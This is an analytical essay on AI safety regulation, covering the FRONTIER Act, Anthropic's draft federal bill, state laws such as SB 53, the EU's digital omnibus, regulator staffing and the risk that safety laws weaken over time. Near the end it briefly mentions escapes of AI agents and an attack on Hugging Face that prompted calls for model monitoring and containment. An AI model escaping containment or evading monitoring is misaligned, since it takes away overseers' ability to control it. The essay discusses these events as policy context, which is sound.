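The FRONTIER Act would also threaten developers' sales. The government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and fine a developer up to $10 million per violation per day for defying the order, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). According to the same summary, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, interprets the bill as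 also overriding the three existing state laws.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and its users. A developer that had stopped testing its models would have produced less of the evidence the government needed, so the threat of a block would do little to protect a testing budget.

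The draft sets no standards for evaluators and does not require them to be licensed. Hashim notes that Bullock expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. A developer cutting costs would be especially keen to buy such audits. The same could happen in Illinois, where the developer also chooses and pays its auditor.

Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. These could protect some work that SB 53 barely covers. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

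Each of these bills could also leave a gap before new rules take effect. Under the June draft, officials would first have to write rules on licensing auditors and on what an audit must include. If the override took effect at once and the rules took two years, developers would have fewer duties during those two years than they have now. The three-year limit on the override would not prevent this. An override that began in January 2027 would last until January 2030 and would probably cancel the first two of Illinois's yearly audits.

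### One national standard or several state ones

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform rules instead of a patchwork. Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The White House wants a lighter law. It has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

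Bullock makes a stronger case for a federal law by comparing what state and federal regulators can do. Under SB 53, xAI can comply by publishing a cursory framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed technical rules, which no state agency can match. This is a serious argument for anyone worried about budget cuts, because a detailed federal minimum would protect more safety work than three laws that enforce vague promises.

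Bullock still considers the June draft harmful on balance as written, because its override of state laws is too broad. No existing law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure which state laws courts would strike down. Bullock would accept Congress replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with equivalent or better federal ones if it left other state laws in place.

Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). It said this federal law should be at least as strong as its own proposal (The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Critics doubt that Anthropic's October draft meets this condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks the draft would probably make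 it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, wants any federal system that replaces state laws to be able to change over time, but under Anthropic's draft only Congress could tighten the rules.

Having several laws also gives some protection against repeal. If each of the three state laws had a 20% chance of repeal in a downturn, and the chances were independent, the probability of losing all three would be 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single federal law with the same chance of repeal. The real chances are not independent, because the same companies would lobby in every state and one vote in Congress could remove all three laws. Even so, a national standard would concentrate the risk in one legislature.

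States are still adding rules. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a bill that Anthropic supports and OpenAI opposes in its current form, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### Delay and simplification in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices would have until August 2028. The package would also extend the lighter paperwork for small companies to somewhat larger ones, and end companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

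The proposal did not change Article 55's four duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 as planned. This round of simplification therefore did not reduce the work required of frontier developers.

The delay is still a warning, because the Commission argued for it partly on grounds of competitiveness, before the high-risk rules had taken effect and without a recession. General-purpose developers may have been left out of the delay because there are few of them and most had already signed the code of practice. If European developers such as Mistral ran short of money, the Commission would face more pressure to relax their duties. It could do much of this without new legislation, for example by updating the code or accepting a looser reading of "appropriate" resources.

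### Regulators with few staff and little independence

A law can also stay in force while its regulator loses staff or never hires enough. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office to have 100 staff working on AI safety, but it has about 40. The omnibus proposal would add to the office's work by making it responsible for many applications that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The office could also come under political pressure to be lenient with a struggling developer, because it is part of the European Commission, whose leaders also want Europe to build a larger AI industry.

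The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS reports that the centre has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. These agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no regulatory powers, so a developer could stop cooperating to save staff time. The June draft would have made the centre a regulator with $100 million a year.

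The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. If the White House can influence which results the centre publishes, a developer with good political connections may have less to fear from a bad result. Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise.

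State agencies, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, have little experience with AI. New York's Department of Financial Services can write some rules, which Bullock thinks could make the state's transparency duties stricter. Illinois has no explicit power to write rules for its audits, and Bullock doubts it could run a complex auditing programme for technology companies based in other states.

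Recessions also shrink state tax revenue, and a governor closing a budget gap may not protect a small AI unit. New York has partly guarded against this by making large developers pay part of the cost of overseeing them. Such funding can last through a recession. California's charge on electricity bills kept bringing in money when the state's own finances were in trouble.

### The regulatory sine curve

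In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor John Coffee (2012) argues that financial regulation tightens after a crisis and loosens as the public loses interest, a cycle he calls the "regulatory sine curve". In his account, banks usually get their way because they are few, rich and well organised, while investors and the public are numerous and poorly organised. A crisis makes people angry enough for a politician to organise them and pass a reform. Afterwards the banks regain their influence. Officials implement the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and legislators eventually cut the law back.

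The cycle can take decades. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities. Regulators began to relax it only in the 1980s, and Congress repealed its main restriction in 1999. According to *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018), the rollback of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the financial crisis, began after only a few years. Congress raised the asset threshold for the closest bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Regulators drafted rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them.

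Coffee accepts that some loosening is sensible, because legislators write crisis laws in a hurry, and he thinks the $50 billion threshold was probably too low. But he considers rules against system-wide risk especially likely to be weakened, because they restrict lending before anything has gone wrong. Both banks and borrowers dislike them, and banks can argue that looser rules will create jobs.

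AI safety laws have the same weakness, since they impose visible costs to prevent disasters that may never happen. Unlike Coffee's examples, the EU's AI Act and SB 53 did not follow a catastrophe, and companies won many concessions before they passed. California's legislators removed the requirement for outside audits and cut the maximum fine, and CSIS reports that New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation after fierce opposition. Because the laws started out weak, there is less to erode and developers have less reason to fight them.

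*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* presents the opposite theory, that repeated crises leave behind ever more regulation, much of it ineffective. An article in the legal publication Lawfare similarly argues that laws without an expiry date tend to remain law, and mentions SB 53. Dodd-Frank gives both theories some support, because the statute survived while Congress and regulators relaxed important parts of it.

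If California raised SB 53's revenue threshold fivefold, as Congress did with the banking threshold, the law's strictest duties would apply only to developers with more than $2.5 billion in yearly revenue. The change would be easy to overlook because Anthropic and OpenAI would have the same duties as before. But a start-up with $600 million in revenue and a very large model could stop publishing a framework just as it began to run out of cash.

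In the digital omnibus, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules less than 18 months after the Act became law, which is faster than the American retreat from Dodd-Frank. This counts against Coffee's view that Europe was better protected from this cycle because no single party or election controls the EU, which makes it harder for lobbyists to capture.

### A downturn or an incident

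Congress passed Dodd-Frank soon after the worst recession in decades and weakened it while the economy was growing, so Coffee's history doesn't show that downturns loosen regulation. People blamed the banks for the recession, which strengthened the case for regulating them. A downturn's effect on AI safety laws may likewise depend on whom voters blame for it.

If AI companies' share prices collapsed, investors would probably demand better financial disclosure, which would not support capability tests. If high interest rates or a general recession caused the downturn, developers could present themselves as victims and argue that safety rules eliminate jobs and help China. The Trump administration already accepts this argument in good times. The argument is probably exaggerated, but banks had some success with similar claims about jobs and credit.

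AI developers are less united against regulation than the banks were, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each backed SB 53 or a stronger version of it. That support could weaken if every developer needed to save money.

Doubts about whether a law will last can lead companies to cut safety work even before anyone repeals it. In the earlier example, the threats of a fine and lost sales were together worth $26 million a year, and the company needed $20 million of that to justify keeping its testing group. If managers think there is less than a 77% chance that the government will still be enforcing the law when a penalty would fall due, they will close the group. A repeal bill that looks likely to pass could therefore lead the company to lay off its evaluators, even if the bill later failed.

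Incidents increase political support for regulation. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to support a federal bill. Hashim thinks the escapes of AI agents in the summer made much stronger laws politically possible. By December 2026 these events had led to lawsuits, official questions and draft bills, but no new federal duty.

A serious incident during a downturn would probably protect the kind of work that could have prevented it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training and testing, and the EU's AI Office asked developers about containment. Neither asked for more alignment research. After a visible failure, legislators can more easily require a company to monitor its models than to find out why they misbehave.
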